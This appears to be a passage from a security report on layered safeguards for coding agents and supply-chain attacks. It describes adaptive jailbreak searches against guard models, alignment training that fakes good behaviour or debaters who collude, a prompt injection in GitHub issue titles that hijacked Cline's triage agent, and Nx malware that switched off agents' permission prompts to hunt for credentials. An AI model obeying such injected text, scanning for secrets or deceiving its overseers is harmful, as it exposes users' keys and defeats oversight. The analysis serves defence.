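A fixed list of actions can't show what happens when an attacker adapts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied adaptive attacks on seven safeguards around two open-weight chat models (models anyone can download). The attacks were jailbreaks, attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests, so the study covers harmful answers, not tool calls. The safeguards included a filter for odd-looking text, a guard model that classifies requests and responses, and detectors that read the chat model's internal activity. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search looked for a wording that would get past a given safeguard.

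Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability to requests:** whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker tailors the wording to each one.
- **Shared failure on prompts:** whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, word for word. This is what the formula with ρ describes and what Yang measured for actions.
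- **Breach rate of the assembled stack:** how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards working together.

On Vicuna, the more weakly protected of the two models, most of the correlation between safeguards arose because attacks succeed more easily with some requests than with others. Pairs of safeguards had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, leaving aside pairs that included the guard model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times on Vicuna with no safeguard, the results had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. No pair of safeguards exceeded that baseline by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise. Adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards.

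Correlations on identical prompts can also mislead by making idle safeguards appear to share a blind spot. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 test prompts and both passed on whatever the chat model answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also running the prompts on the undefended model to expose such idle layers.

What matters to an operator is the breach rate of the assembled stack, and the other measurements don't predict it. The guard model did most of the blocking, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it:

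| Estimate for six safeguards on Vicuna | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate breach rates | 14% |
| Requests that beat every safeguard separately | 47% |
| Attack on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Attack on the best single safeguard | 65% |

An engineer who assumed the safeguards failed independently would multiply the attacker's success rates against each one, as we did here with the rates Alotaibi and Ahmed published. Counting the requests that got past every safeguard when each was tested separately accounts for much of the overlap, but this estimate was still too optimistic. The six layers together cut the attacker's success by about 7 percentage points compared with the best one alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member. On the other model, Llama 2, the six-layer stack let through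 6.3%, compared with a prediction of 1.3%.

The safeguards interfere with each other in ways that separate tests can't detect. One adds an instruction to the prompt and another runs altered copies of the prompt, so each changes what the model produces and what the other safeguards receive. This interference also made the stack refuse more harmless requests. On Vicuna, all seven safeguards together refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with the 60% expected from the separate tests and 8% for the undefended model.

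The results also depend on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of attempts by the main attack but 19% by a second attack, which tried about one-thirtieth as many wordings and used another language model to rewrite the request until it looked harmless. Two layers that look independent under one attack may therefore not be independent under another. Vicuna and Llama 2 are small, old models by the standards of late 2026, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to a current coding agent. Interference between layers is a more general problem, and operators can find it only by attacking the stack they actually use.

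### Failure modes shared by alignment techniques

The models inside these stacks may also share weaknesses because of how developers train them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and ask which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. They point out that ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated.

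Three of the techniques are easy to add to today's training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI model's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge that these share almost all their failure modes. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, if good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations, or if checking an answer were not much easier than producing one. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the basic training process that all three share.

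They find it more promising to combine debate, where two models argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Debate might expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude, which doesn't affect representation engineering. In their analysis, only alignment training that generalises in dangerous ways clearly threatens both.

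This analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. A list of shared failure modes doesn't measure how likely each condition is, so it can't supply a value for ρ or β. Still, it suggests one reason a judge model may not be an independent check on an agent. If the same company trained both with the same techniques, a condition that makes training fail for one could make it fail for the other.

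### What a correlated layer still adds

Even when two layers' failures are correlated, the second helps whenever it catches something the first misses. In Yang's test, adding Haiku to Opus cut the share of harmful actions that got through from 10.5% to 5.2%. This halved the risk on that route, although independent failures would have reduced the share to 1.1%.

Knight and Leveson's data also show a benefit from voting. A single program failed on about 700 of a million tests on average, while a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. Independent failures would have reduced that to about 1. In the repetition by Ron and colleagues, voting cut the average from 387 failures to 131. Ghanem cites a third experiment, in which a vote among five AI-written programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

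Correlation weakens Lohn's hopeful conclusion about extra layers. In the previous section's example, a fourth independent control cut the chance of success for an attacker with 1,000 attempts from 63% to under 10%. If the fourth control is instead a second judge that misses half of the attacks the first one misses, the attacker's chance falls only to about 39%. The operator may still find that worthwhile, but must also consider the second judge's cost and any harmless actions it blocks.

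An operator who adds another judge as an extra layer seems to gain little by choosing one from a different company. Yang tested a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that it and GPT-5.5 together amounted to only about 1.3 layers on the stricter count, no better than two Claude models. The reason may be that companies train their models on overlapping public data, as Ghanem suggests. Ron and colleagues likewise found that changing the coding agent or the programming language did not reliably make programs fail in different ways.

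In tests of agent controls, the difference between layers that has mattered is how they reach their decisions. On Yang's main data, the rule layer, which matches text, and the judges, which interpret it, rarely missed the same actions. Ghanem argues more generally that fixed checks like these don't share a language model's assumptions but cover only the faults that someone designed them to find. An operator therefore needs layers that work differently and are each effective against the attacks in question. A layer that misses half of those attacks can at best halve the number that get through, unless it happens to catch the ones the other layer misses.

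Yang's comparison covered only text patterns and chat models. Unlike either, a sandbox doesn't assess commands, so one would expect it to share fewer failures with a judge than a second judge would, but Yang didn't test one. Yang recommends measuring the assembled stack instead of trusting such expectations, as do Alotaibi and Ahmed.

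## Code that runs before or beneath the runtime controls

Yang tested safeguards by sending every action or prompt through them, as did Alotaibi and Ahmed. In a working agent, though, each layer checks only what the harness passes to it. Other code on the machine runs before the harness starts, or beneath it in the interpreter and libraries it needs, and even a perfect judge model would not stop that code.

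### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them could write and run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

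- **It must be tamper-proof.** Otherwise an attacker can change the checks.
- **It must always be invoked.** If the checks don't apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- **It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson shows how a Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. Even if the operating system is counted as part of the mechanism, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had broken into it more than once.

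Controls inside an agent's process have much the same problems. The harness calls the rule filter and the judge only for tool calls, but installers, updates and hooks act without making any. By Anderson's rule, these are all part of the security mechanism. The controls also aren't tamper-proof. Code in the same process shares the same memory, so a library that the harness loads can often replace the function that consults the filter with one that always approves. The larger harnesses are also far too long for anyone to verify completely. The judge is a language model, which people can test but not verify line by line, and Anderson points out that a system's security is still unknown after testers fail to break it.

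Anderson also wanted the security software to come from a secure build environment, because a corrupted compiler could add a hidden way in. (The next section covers attacks on that environment.)

### From installation to the first tool call

Suppose the developer in the running example installs an agent written in Python, then opens it in a project downloaded from the internet. The installer fetches the agent and its dependencies and may run code from any of them. PyPI (2026), the main registry for Python packages, reports that malware in releases of two libraries, litellm and telnyx, ran on installation, collected credentials and sent them to a remote server.

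When the developer starts the agent, the Python interpreter first processes certain files in its environment, some of which can contain code. The harness then loads its libraries and any extensions the developer has added. Next, it checks the project folder for settings and asks the developer whether they trust the project. The model can propose an action only after these steps.

| Step | Code that can run | Controls that act on it |
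|---|---|---|
| The developer installs the agent | Install scripts of the agent and its dependencies | None |
| The interpreter starts | Start-up files left by any installed package | None |
| The harness loads | Its libraries and extensions | None |
| The harness reads the project's settings | None, if the harness waits for the user's answer | None |
| The user accepts the trust prompt | The project's hooks and MCP servers | The trust prompt |
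| The model makes its first tool call | The tool | The rule filter, and the judge for most calls |
| The model runs its first shell command | The command and the programs it starts | The rule filter, the judge and the sandbox |

The example agent's three controls take effect only in the last two rows. Each automatic update repeats the steps from the top of the table, so the unprotected steps recur for as long as the developer uses the agent.

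The sandbox restricts a start-up file in the project's environment if the agent starts Python with a shell command, but it doesn't restrict a start-up file in the agent's own environment. The same is true of the malicious dependency in the running example. If the developer starts Python from an ordinary terminal, the agent's controls don't apply.

### Settings that took effect before the trust prompt

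Claude Code lets a project keep settings in its repository so that everyone on a team gets the same set-up. Anyone who can change the repository can also change those settings. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, examined what an attacker could do with the settings and found three flaws. Anthropic fixed all three before Check Point published the details in February 2026.

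CVE-2025-59536 involved MCP servers, which Claude Code starts by running commands listed in the repository. Claude Code was supposed to ask the user first, but the project's own settings could approve the servers in advance. Donenfeld and Vanunu tested this with a command that opened the calculator, which appeared on top of the trust prompt before they could answer it. An attacker could have run any command with the developer's privileges. Anthropic fixed the flaw 19 days after the report, and Claude Code now waits for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings.

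The other numbered flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the developer's API key, which gives access to Anthropic's models at the customer's expense. A project's settings could change the server that Claude Code contacted, and the program sent several requests before the user answered the trust prompt. Each request contained the full key, so starting Claude Code in a malicious project would have sent the key to the attacker. The fix took 61 days, and Claude Code now sends no requests until the user accepts the prompt.

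TechRadar reports severity scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the MCP flaw and 5.3 for the key flaw. That order seems right, since a command running on the developer's machine could take the API key along with everything else the developer can read. Still, a stolen key can do more than run up one person's bill. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that it gave access to files that colleagues had uploaded to the same workspace, Anthropic's shared storage area for a team. The service normally blocks downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by having Claude make a copy. The key also let them delete and add files.

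The rule filter, judge and sandbox would not have helped in either case. The model had not proposed anything, so there was no tool call to check, and MCP servers run outside the sandbox. The MCP flaw also broke the tamper-proof requirement, because the untrusted project could supply the approval meant to restrain it.

The third flaw, which has no CVE number, concerned hooks. Claude Code did ask first, but its warning that it might execute files "with your permission" led the researchers to expect a second prompt before anything ran. Instead, the hook ran as soon as they accepted. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

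The fixes still depend heavily on the user's answer to one prompt. Accepting it allows the project's hooks to run, and the user may have no idea what they do. Users who approve nearly every permission prompt are probably not much more careful with one that appears whenever they open an unfamiliar project. Skills have a similar weakness. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user approves a skill once and the permission then persists, without further prompts for individual actions.

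Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated the flaws they found on their own machines, but attackers have used project settings against real repositories. In June 2026, the security company StepSecurity described an attack in which four configuration files in a repository all led to the same credential-stealing program. One file defined a task that the code editor VS Code ran when a developer opened the folder. No agent was involved, so moving an agent's trust prompt earlier would not have stopped that task.

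### The two malicious Agent Framework releases

Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents. On November 17, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of its Python package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, on PyPI. Microsoft confirmed on November 25 that both uploads were unauthorised and contained code for stealing credentials. Its statement, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* by product architect Taylor (2026), called the temporary closure of the project's source repository a necessary precaution. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), Microsoft said that the attack had not affected the toolkit's other Python packages or its .NET version.

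The attacker put the code in a .pth file, which Python processes whenever it starts. These files mainly tell Python where to look for libraries, but they can also run code. Starting any Python program in the affected environment therefore ran the attacker's code, even if that program had nothing to do with agents. Both releases still depended on the toolkit's genuine core, so Agent Framework worked as usual while the stealer ran in the background (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, 2026).

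The stealer collected passwords and keys from credential files and from the settings of up to 300 other running processes. It also tried to get new access tokens from cloud and build services, although StepSecurity told users that nobody had confirmed whether any service issued one. It then sent what it found to an outside server in a single request.

PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The attacker could still publish, and uploaded the second version two minutes later. PyPI removed that one after about eight minutes. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads of the malicious versions, based on the package's average download rate. That total roughly fits the first version's 31 minutes alone, and counting both versions would give closer to 190. Both figures are guesses, and the number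 of people who lost credentials is unknown.

Build jobs faced the greatest risk, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. Many projects specify a minimum package version rather than an exact one, so a job that did a fresh install during those minutes could pick up a malicious release automatically. The stealer then had the same access as the job. If the job was only testing or packaging software, there may have been no agent running, and therefore no agent controls to bypass.

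This start-up mechanism also complicates the clean-up, because the tool that normally removes Python packages is a Python program, and running it can trigger the stealer again. StepSecurity therefore advised people to isolate affected machines before using Python at all, then rebuild them from a clean base. It also warned that replacing stored passwords would not cancel tokens that a cloud service had already issued.

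### Moving enforcement outside the agent's process

Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) argues that an agent's controls should run outside the agent, because anyone who corrupts the agent's runtime also corrupts the controls inside it. Traefik has an interest in this conclusion because it sells gateways that run controls outside the agent, but the argument follows from Anderson's first requirement. Traefik goes too far in claiming that a prompt injection can override controls in the same way as a malicious library. A malicious library can change the harness itself, whereas a model misled by hostile text still has to act through the harness.

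An operator can put controls outside the agent's process. The operating system can confine the whole agent to a container, a virtual machine or a separate user account. A network gateway can limit which servers the agent contacts. A credential broker, which is a separate program, can hold the keys and either use them on the agent's behalf or issue temporary ones.

| Where the control runs | What it protects if the agent's process is corrupt | What it can't detect | What it must trust |
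|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Nothing reliably | Code that acts without a tool call | The interpreter, every library in the process and the settings |
| Operating system | Files and programs outside the agent's limits | The purpose of an action within those limits | The kernel, the isolation software and whoever sets the limits |
| Network gateway | Data that would have to go to a forbidden server | Damage on the machine, or theft through a permitted service | The gateway, its list of servers and the absence of another way out |
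| Credential broker | The long-lived keys it holds | Whether a permitted request serves the user or an attacker | The broker and its method of identifying who is asking |

Any of these could have limited the Agent Framework theft. The stealer would normally not have found the developer's cloud keys or the settings of outside processes if it had run in a container with only the project's files. A gateway with a short list of permitted servers would have blocked the request that carried the stolen data, unless the server the attacker chose was on the list. It would also have kept the API key in Check Point's demonstration from reaching an unfamiliar server.

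The credential broker is the least straightforward case because its protection depends on its design. The stealer requested new tokens from services that, much like brokers, give temporary credentials to programs running on an approved machine. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request tokens is itself a credential, so replacing the stored keys is not enough. A broker that gives a powerful token to any program on the machine would give one to the stealer too. A broker is safer if it carries out narrow requests itself and never releases the key, or if its tokens expire quickly and permit very little. Even then, while malicious code is running inside the agent, it can request anything the agent is allowed to request.

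Outside controls also lack the information that makes a judge model useful. When an agent uploads a file to the company's source repository, the gateway can identify the destination but usually can't determine whether the developer asked for the upload. The judge can check the upload against the developer's messages. An operator who moved every check outside would lose protection against a misled model misusing its legitimate access.

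Li and colleagues note that skills don't have to declare, in any binding form, which files and connections they need, so a user can't tell whether a given sandbox is adequate. Isolation also differs between products. The same skill runs in a sandbox through Anthropic's API but can run with the user's full permissions in Claude Code, unless the user turns on its newer isolation modes.

When the outer control is a container, the developer has to create it first, then install and update the agent inside it. If the developer installs the agent on an ordinary machine and creates the container afterwards, the install scripts have already run with access to every key. The container's security also depends on where the container software and the operating system beneath it came from. Anderson gives the example of a database program that checks every request correctly but runs on a standard commercial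 operating system. Someone who had planted a backdoor in that operating system could switch off the program's checks.

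## How build and release pipelines are taken over

An operator who confines a whole agent to a container still depends on the maker's build pipeline, which determines what is in the package. Since August 2025, attackers have repeatedly used projects' own pipelines to publish malicious releases.

### From a code change to a published package

Many open-source projects build their releases with GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub. A release goes through four steps:

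1. An event triggers a workflow, which is a list of jobs kept in the project's repository. The event may be a maintainer merging a change, a nightly timer, or a stranger opening an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code).
2. A runner, usually a temporary machine, carries out each job. It fetches the source code, the dependencies and any tools the job uses. To save time, it may also restore a cache, which is a bundle of files that an earlier job saved.
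3. The job receives credentials. These may be secrets that the project has stored with GitHub, such as a publishing token, or a short-lived identity token that GitHub issues on the spot.
4. The job builds and tests the package and uploads it to a registry, which checks the credential and releases the new version.

Identity tokens let a project publish packages without sharing a long-lived secret with the registry, so there is no such publishing token to steal. GitHub signs a statement of which repository and workflow are running, and the registry checks that statement before accepting the package (Trail of Bits, *Trusted publishing*, 2023). However, malicious code that gets inside the authorised job may be able to use the job's identity.

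A job that builds a stranger's pull request runs the stranger's code, so it shouldn't be able to reach anything valuable. The release job should run only code that the maintainers have approved. That separation fails if the low-trust job can start the release job, or can change something the release job uses, such as a cache. It also fails if an outsider controls a tool that the release job downloads, or the account of someone who can approve a release.

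### The agent that sorted Cline's issues

On December 21, 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow in which another agent, Claude Code, read and sorted each new issue on the project's public GitHub page. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude Code could run shell commands (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*).

The workflow could read the source code and write on issues, but it couldn't change the code. However, a stranger could use instructions hidden in an issue's title to make the agent run commands on the runner. Rizwan compares this to giving every GitHub user shell access. The triage job also shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. Someone who controlled the triage agent could therefore alter files that the release job later loaded, and the release job had access to Cline's publishing tokens.

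Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, but Cline didn't act until Khan made it public on February 9. Its developers then removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour and began replacing the tokens. They correctly replaced the tokens for two extension marketplaces, but for npm they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but didn't list the exposed token.

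At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and an install script that installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token about eight hours later. StepSecurity estimated that people downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

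Rizwan rates the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and nobody received malicious code. That rating is fair, but the outcome depended on which install script the attacker chose, and a different one could have copied the developers' keys.

In this case, one AI agent was the entry point and another was the product. The triage job was only supposed to read text, but its agent had a shell and could turn text into commands, so a stranger didn't need a job that ran outsiders' code. The product's own runtime controls were irrelevant because install scripts run before the agent starts. Runtime controls on the triage agent, however, could have protected Cline's users. If that agent had been unable to run shell commands, a misleading issue title could have done little more than make it mislabel an issue.

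Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with trusted publishing, the identity-token method that Trail of Bits describes.

### Malware that put victims' agents to work

An earlier attack, on Nx, involved agents in a different way. Nx is a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects. On August 26, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of it on npm, which stayed available for about five hours. According to Nx, the attacker got in through a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. The workflow ran with the repository's privileges and could run a title as code. The developers had removed it from the main branch, but an old branch still contained a copy. The attacker used that copy to reach the publishing workflow and steal the npm token.

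The install script in the malicious versions looked for AI agents on the victim's machine, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. When it found one, it switched off the agent's permission prompts at launch and asked it, in ordinary English, to list files likely to contain keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then posted the stolen data to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

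The malware already ran with the user's rights, so the agents gave it no new access. But they let it search unfamiliar machines more flexibly, and a malware scanner is less likely to recognise a request in English than code that opens a list of well-known credential files. Victims' careful use of permission prompts made no difference, because whoever starts an agent can choose its settings. If an agent had no sandbox, the main remaining safeguard was that the model might refuse the request.

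### A security scanner with access to the publishing token

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests from agents and other programs to many model providers. It often holds the keys for all of them, which makes it a valuable target. In March 2026, an attacker reached it through Trivy, a tool that projects use to scan their software for known flaws.

On March 19, a group called TeamPCP used a service account for the Trivy scanner to release a malicious version of it, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on the package that runs Trivy inside GitHub Actions. Projects use these tags, which are labels such as "version 0.30", to choose a release. The package's owner can point a tag at different code, so a project could request the same version as the day before and receive malware.

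LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, points out that the pipeline gave Trivy and other tools access to all its secrets, including the token for publishing on PyPI. A scanner does not need a publishing token to examine software. On March 24, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

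The response was quick partly because of a mistake in the malware. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malware used a start-up file that runs whenever Python starts, like the one in the Agent Framework attack. But the malware also started Python itself, so the file ran again and again until one user's computer ran out of memory. The user traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the finding. Despite the quick response, the security company Hudson Rock later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in this attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

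LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated environments for tests and scans, a separate repository for releases, trusted publishing and signed container images. These changes address most of what went wrong in March. Yet LiteLLM reports that on October 21 its pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version.

This time the attacker got in with a key that LiteLLM had exposed and failed to revoke. On May 27, somebody accidentally put the master key to an experimental agent platform in a public repository, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. The platform's agents proposed code changes using a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of the whole organisation. On October 10, the attacker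 used the master key to extract that token, which gave them control of every LiteLLM repository. They then obtained tokens belonging to two engineers.

LiteLLM had required each release to be approved from an account locked to a particular device. Earlier that week, it had relaxed this rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the malicious release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. The two checks were supposed to be independent, but they had a common cause of failure because the owner's token led to both engineers' tokens.

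The malicious version was on PyPI for about 100 minutes and received about 49,000 downloads, twelve times as many as the unauthorised version of Cline in about a fifth of the time. Estimating how many people receive a malicious release therefore requires knowing how popular the package is as well as how long the release stays up.

### From TanStack to GitHub's own repositories

TanStack makes JavaScript libraries for web applications. One of its workflows measured how much each pull request would change the size of a library, which required building code submitted by strangers. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the workflow's author tried to keep that job at low trust by giving it read-only permissions. However, those permissions don't cover GitHub's cache, which uses a separate internal token, so the job could still save files to the cache that the release job used.

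On the morning of May 11, 2026 (all times UTC), an attacker opened a pull request whose code saved altered files in that cache. The attacker then removed the code and closed the pull request, but the altered files stayed in the cache. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which triggered the release job. The job restored the cache, and the malicious code in it took an identity token from the runner's memory. By 19:26, the attacker had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

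The tests in the release job failed, so the job skipped its normal publishing step, but the malicious code published the packages anyway by contacting npm directly. An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack considers the failed tests lucky, since a more careful attacker could have published quietly for hours. Its maintainers couldn't withdraw most of the packages themselves, because npm doesn't allow this when other packages depend on them, and waiting for npm's staff added hours of delay.

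TanStack describes the attack as a chain of three vulnerabilities: a job that built strangers' code, a shared cache, and an identity token that any code in the release job could access. The attacker needed all three, so fixing any one would have stopped this attack. But all three were publicly known weaknesses, and an attacker who can search many projects only has to find one project that still has all three.

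The malware spread quickly because it collected credentials wherever someone installed it, then tried to publish infected versions of any other packages the victim maintained. LiteLLM reports that the wider campaign reached more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including Mistral AI's Python library.

At 20:43 the same evening, a contributor to Nx installed one of the TanStack packages while working on an unrelated project. Hsu, in *Postmortem*, explains that the project was set to reject packages less than seven days old, and this one was 77 minutes old. But the project's version of its package manager was too old to support the setting and ignored it without a warning. Within a minute, the attacker was using the contributor's GitHub token to change Nx's repositories.

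A week later, on May 18, the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code. Nx already required a second person to approve releases from its main repositories, but not from the extension's. A maintainer caught the release only because Microsoft's marketplace sent its routine email about a new version when none was due, and removed it about 17 minutes after the upload. Open VSX, another marketplace, doesn't send such emails, and the malicious version stayed there for 36 minutes.

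Nobody is sure how many people received it. Microsoft counted 28 installations, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads. Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations, which may include automatic updates and repeated starts on the same machine.

One of the affected machines belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) refers only to a "poisoned VS Code extension", but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies the extension as Nx Console. The attacker claimed to have copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, which GitHub called broadly consistent with its findings. GitHub found no sign that customers' own repositories were affected. As a precaution, it replaced several keys, including the one it uses to sign updates to the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers. If the attacker had obtained that key, they could have signed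 a malicious update as GitHub.

The attacker took one week to get from a pull request on a web library to the internal code of the company whose service ran the pipeline. At each step, a single installation on the right person's machine was enough.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and which build process produced a package. Attestations did not expose the malicious TanStack release. Hsu writes that the malicious versions "carried valid npm provenance" and that users could not distinguish them from legitimate releases. TanStack's post-mortem doesn't discuss attestations, but its account of how the attacker logged in to npm fits Hsu's. The attacker published through the project's own trusted-publishing identity, and Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* adds that the publishing workflow was unmodified.

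The attestations were accurate in that the packages came from TanStack's release workflow, running for TanStack's repository. But such attestations don't establish which program inside the job made a package, or whether a maintainer wanted to release it. TanStack complains that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases, so any code in the authorised workflow can obtain a token to publish.

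Provenance would have been more useful against the Cline attack. The attacker had a stolen token but no access to the release job at the time, so they probably couldn't have produced a valid attestation. But Cline wasn't yet publishing attestations, so nobody would have noticed that one was missing. Help Net Security reports that in LiteLLM's October attack, the container image's build records gave the source repository as Berri-AI/litellm, whereas the real one is BerriAI/litellm. A user who checked only that the image had a valid signature would have missed the extra hyphen.

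### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

In these attacks, a package could contain malicious code even though the project's source code was clean. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the most extreme version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. That version involves compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run.

Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find this alteration, so the attacker adds a second one, which detects when the compiler is compiling its own source code and inserts both alterations into the result. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes both alterations from the source. The source code is now clean, but anyone who uses the corrupted compiler to build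 a new compiler from it gets another corrupted compiler. Thompson concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, can't protect people from a corrupted tool that processes it.

David A. Wheeler proposed a test for such corruption in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. The method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler, A the program that supposedly came from it, and T an unrelated compiler that can also compile s. The tester then takes three steps:

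1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, X.
2. Compile s with X to get another compiler, Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A normally differ in machine code because different compilers produced them. But if A is a faithful build of s, both implement s, so they should produce the same output from the same source code. Compiling s with A should reproduce A, so compiling s with X should also produce A. If Y and A are identical, A corresponds to its source code. If A contains Thompson's alterations and T doesn't, Y will lack them and differ from A.

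Compiler T can contain bugs, and even backdoors, as long as it compiles the source code s correctly and has no backdoor that affects this test. This requirement is weaker than the independence that Knight and Leveson looked for in separately written programs, because two compilers can share many accidental bugs without sharing a backdoor. Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including the widely used GCC.

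The method requires the compiler to give exactly the same output each time, so a date or a random number in the output can spoil the comparison. A match shows that the program corresponds to its source code, but does not rule out a backdoor in that source. The test also covers only one compiler, not the runners, caches, scanners and operating system in the rest of the pipeline.

The underlying idea also applies to packages. A second party can build the same source code on separate machines and compare the result with the published version. After its incident, Cline similarly compared its published npm packages, file by file, with the matching source code. Such a comparison would probably have exposed the TanStack packages, because they contained a large script that wasn't in the source. But if the second build had restored the same poisoned cache, both builds could have contained the malicious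 code.

### Credentials that stay useful after a theft

In all of these attacks, credentials let the attackers move from one system to the next. Trivy's service account led them to LiteLLM's publishing token, and the malicious LiteLLM releases collected users' keys. TanStack's identity token led to an Nx contributor's GitHub token, which led to a GitHub employee's machine. The developer in the running example holds a token for their company's source repositories, so anyone who steals it may also be able to publish software to that company's customers.

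How much a defender can do after a theft depends on how long the attacker waits. The software company Grafana Labs was another victim of the TanStack packages. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the malicious code ran on the company's machines at 19:21 on May 11, less than a minute after the first upload. Grafana replaced the credentials it believed were affected but missed one. An attacker first used that credential 60 hours later, copied all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay.

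| Victim | Credential | When the attacker could first have taken it | Known harmful use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | npm publishing token | By February 9, 2026 | February 17 | At least 8 days |
| LiteLLM, March | PyPI publishing token | March 19 | March 24 | Up to 5 days |
| TanStack | Short-lived identity token | May 11, during the release job | The same job | Under 5 minutes |
| Grafana Labs | Credential missed in the clean-up | May 11 | May 14 | 60 hours |
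| Nx | Contributor's GitHub token | May 11 | May 11 | Under 1 minute |
| LiteLLM, October | Master key to an agent platform | May 27 | October 10 | 136 days |

The defenders at Cline, at Grafana and, in October, at LiteLLM knew that credentials were exposed and had days or months to revoke them, but each overlooked one. Even with only a 1% chance of overlooking each credential, a company that has to replace 100 of them has a 63% chance of missing at least one. Cline now tests whether the old credential still works instead of relying on a list of active ones.

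Short-lived tokens expire before anyone has to revoke them, but they didn't stop the TanStack attacker, whose malicious code sat in the cache for nearly eight hours and took a fresh token when the release job ran. During those hours there was no stolen credential to revoke, and the maintainers could have stopped the attack only by noticing the pull request or clearing the cache.

In the Nx case, the attacker used the contributor's token before anyone could revoke it. But the malicious extension didn't appear for another week, and throughout that time Nx's audit log contained signs of the intruder, including deleted records of workflow runs, which nobody was monitoring. Hsu also notes that any core contributor could publish Nx Console alone, so one person's stolen access was enough for a release.

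## Packaging errors and tampered distribution channels

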